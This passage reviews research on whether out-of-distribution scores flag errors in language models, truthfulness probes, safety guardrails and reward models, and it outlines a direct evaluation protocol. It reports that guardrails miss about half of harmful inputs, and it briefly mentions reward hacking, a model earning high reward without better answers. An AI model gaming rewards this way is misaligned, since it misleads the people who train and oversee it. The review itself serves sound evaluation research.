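Recent results for distance scores on generated text are poor. Agnimo and colleagues tested their 46 scores on 12 combinations of three models and four tasks. Mahalanobis distance and a variant that also measures distance from general background text were each among the five worst scores in ten of the combinations. They suggest this is because the model produces wrong answers in the same way as right ones, so a wrong answer need not look unusual. The choice of layer and reference data may also have hurt these scores.

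No score was reliable in every setting. For a given model, the scores' ranking on one task barely correlated with their ranking on another (rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13). The three models were small and at least two years old, because the researchers needed models whose answers people had already labelled.

Distances may still contain some information about errors. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a Mahalanobis distance for every token in several layers, then trains a linear regression on labelled answers to weight and combine the distances. The result is an error predictor built from OOD scores.

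*What's on My Network?* (2025) shows that a distance alarm can add little when a model is already accurate. Its language model identifies the makers of internet-connected devices, and the system abstains when a device's embedding is too far from the centre of the predicted maker's cluster. The system answered 84.8% of cases, and its accuracy on those was 0.44 percentage points higher than on all cases. These figures and the paper's count of remaining errors imply an error rate of about 6% among rejected cases and 3.4% among accepted ones. The alarm predicted errors, but it rejected about 15 correct answers for each error it caught.

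*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its models classify C and C++ functions by whether they contain a security flaw. Each flawed function is paired with its repaired version, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test set includes familiar kinds of code, new repair patterns, whole projects left out of training, and flaws disclosed later. The researchers scored each test function by its average cosine distance from its nearest training examples, then divided the test set into ten groups by distance.

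As distance increased, accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points, to near the level of guessing. The kind of shift also mattered, because the unfamiliar projects lowered accuracy the most even though the later flaws were farthest from the training data. An alarm with a single distance threshold would therefore go off most often for the later flaws rather than for the unfamiliar projects.

Some errors also occurred because inputs were too close to certain training examples. The researchers ranked repaired functions by their similarity to flawed ones in the training data. The model wrongly flagged 9.4% of the least similar tenth and 58.8% of the most similar tenth. Distance from the training data as a whole may miss these cases, much as it missed the dogs whose features looked like those of cats.

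### Confidence and what training does to it

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested confidence based on token probabilities. For multiple-choice tasks, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total for all valid labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. Across five models and seven tasks, this confidence distinguished correct answers from errors fairly well, with average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81, but it was poorly calibrated and tended to be close to zero or one.

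The researchers argue that learning to predict text encourages calibrated probabilities, because the best prediction matches the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning instead rewards good answers, so the model concentrates its probability on the answers that get the highest reward. To test this, they further trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

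| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's abstract says GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show the effect of that earlier training. It does show that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration on the tasks used for training. The training data covered all seven tasks, so the comparison gives no evidence about unfamiliar ones.

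Better calibration also made thresholds more useful. The system looked up extra information whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31% in the original model, but from 2% to 84% after fine-tuning.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has better evidence on reinforcement learning and unfamiliar tasks. It trained models on one question-answering dataset and tested them on six others. On those six, models rewarded only for correct answers were worse calibrated than the base model. Models also rewarded for accurate confidence were much better calibrated than the base model, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

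Two later papers also report training methods that improve calibration on unseen benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports this improvement without a large loss of accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) reports the lowest ECE on two of its three unfamiliar datasets, but on SimpleQA, which it describes as a more extreme shift, a rival method did better with the larger of two models. These studies compare whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether an OOD score could identify the individual questions on which confidence is too high.

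Models can also be overconfident on familiar inputs. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis registered in advance. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. One set, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to guess the age at death and state how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability.

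For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. The two questions differ by a single number, so their embeddings and perplexities should be almost identical. The overconfidence came from difficulty, and an OOD score could hardly have detected it. Conversely, if unfamiliar prompts in a test happen to be harder, an OOD score may appear to work only because it tracks difficulty.

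The models marketed for reasoning were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. These figures come from one unusual task and may not hold for current models.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's confidence predicted its errors best on tasks where the model was strong. Confidence may therefore help least on weak tasks, where it is most needed. An OOD score that identified those tasks could add useful information, even if it ranked individual answers badly.

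### Truthfulness probes

A truthfulness probe uses a model's internal features to estimate whether a statement is true. Haller and colleagues studied how such probes respond to unfamiliar wording. They altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. For each version of a dataset, they trained and tested a new probe and compared its AUROC with the average perplexity of the statements.

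The probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements. Probe performance fell as perplexity rose, on all datasets and to some extent in all four model families. Because each probe was trained on the altered statements, the decline suggests that the features themselves contained less usable information about truth.

Translation was the exception, because it hardly raised perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did. A perplexity alarm calibrated on typos would therefore miss it. Topics with higher perplexity were not consistently more fragile either. The study compares averages over whole datasets, so it does not show whether perplexity can identify the individual statements a probe gets wrong.

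Other studies trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that probes performed about equally well when the two datasets had different perplexities. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes for correct answers transferred between mathematics datasets, although they were less well calibrated on harder problems. They did not transfer reliably from logic puzzles to mathematics. A change of subject may therefore affect a probe's performance more than a change in perplexity does.

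### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier, or guardrail, decides whether a prompt or answer is harmful. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guardrails on 13 datasets. Their average accuracy was between 58% and 69%, and they missed about half of the inputs they should have flagged. The researchers then trained or prompted other models to predict whether each decision was correct. Each test used a dataset that these models had not seen.

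The best predictor for each guardrail was right 79% to 84% of the time, but its advantage varied by dataset. For one guardrail, it raised average accuracy by 11 points, yet on seven of the 13 datasets it did no better than trusting every decision. Predictors that gave a probability often still ranked decisions usefully on new datasets, even though their calibration was worse there. With the best rankings, the system could keep 37.5% to 52% of a guardrail's decisions at an observed error rate of 15%.

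This experiment tests a second opinion, because a guardrail has only two possible answers and predicting that it is wrong amounts to choosing the other one. The strongest predictors used a large general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, which may have been better at recognising harmful text. The experiment does not show whether the guardrails' errors were concentrated on inputs far from their training data.

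Guardrails can also be confidently wrong on new data. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures the share of inputs in held-out benchmarks that a guardrail misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guardrails tested but had a substantially higher share of these errors than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. The paper does not test whether an OOD alarm would catch these errors.

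### Reward models

A reward model scores answers to train another model. These scores usually have no natural scale, so testing calibration requires converting them to confidences first. *WildReward* (2026) converts the difference $d$ between the scores of two answers to a confidence, $1/(1+e^{-(ad+b)})$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to labelled pairs. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. The tester can then compare the confidences with how often the preferred answer was better.

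Some reward models estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that they overestimated this chance, especially on harder problems and for solutions by weaker models. Recalibration largely removed the bias. Both cases may be unfamiliar to the reward model, but solutions also fail more often in them, so this result alone can't show whether unfamiliarity or the higher failure rate explains the larger overestimates.

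Training is a demanding test of a reward model because the model being trained keeps changing its answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four models, then used it unchanged to train a fifth. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy. An alarm that sounded because the answers came from a new model would have been needless here.

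*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that distance and uncertainty gave opposite signals. More conservative training, which kept models closer to their starting behaviour, produced answers closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about those answers. The paper links conservative training to more reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers. An alarm based on distance would have given weaker warnings as this risk grew.

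### A direct test

Few studies measure whether an OOD score identifies the inputs on which a language model, safety classifier or reward model is wrong or overconfident. The 13 datasets that Faulkner and colleagues used would suit such a test. For each guardrail, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Set the detector's reference data. This should be the guardrail's own training data if it is available, and otherwise 12 of the datasets. The remaining dataset is for testing.
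2. Compute each test input's distance from the reference data, and record the guardrail's confidence, whether it was right, and the length of the input.
3. Have people check the labels on a random sample of near and far inputs.
4. Compute the failure AUROC of the distance within the test dataset, and compare it with those of confidence and length.
5. Run the regression of correctness on confidence and distance, with length and a measure of difficulty added. Difficulty could be the share of other guardrails that got the input wrong.
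6. Repeat with each dataset in turn as the test set, and report the results separately as well as together.

The fifth step requires about 200 near inputs and 200 far ones at the same confidence to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%. Some of the 13 datasets have only 400 to 550 inputs, so splitting them into several levels of confidence would leave too few at each level.

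For a general language model, the tester can also hold difficulty roughly constant by rewriting questions. The tester asks each question in ordinary wording, with an unusual word order and in translation, so that the correct answer stays the same. If distance or perplexity predicts errors, the model should fail more often on the versions with higher scores. The results of Haller and colleagues suggest that perplexity could predict errors across changes in word order but not across translations, so the tester should report results for each kind of rewriting separately. Artificial rewrites are unlike most real prompts, so the tester should repeat the comparison on prompts that users have written.
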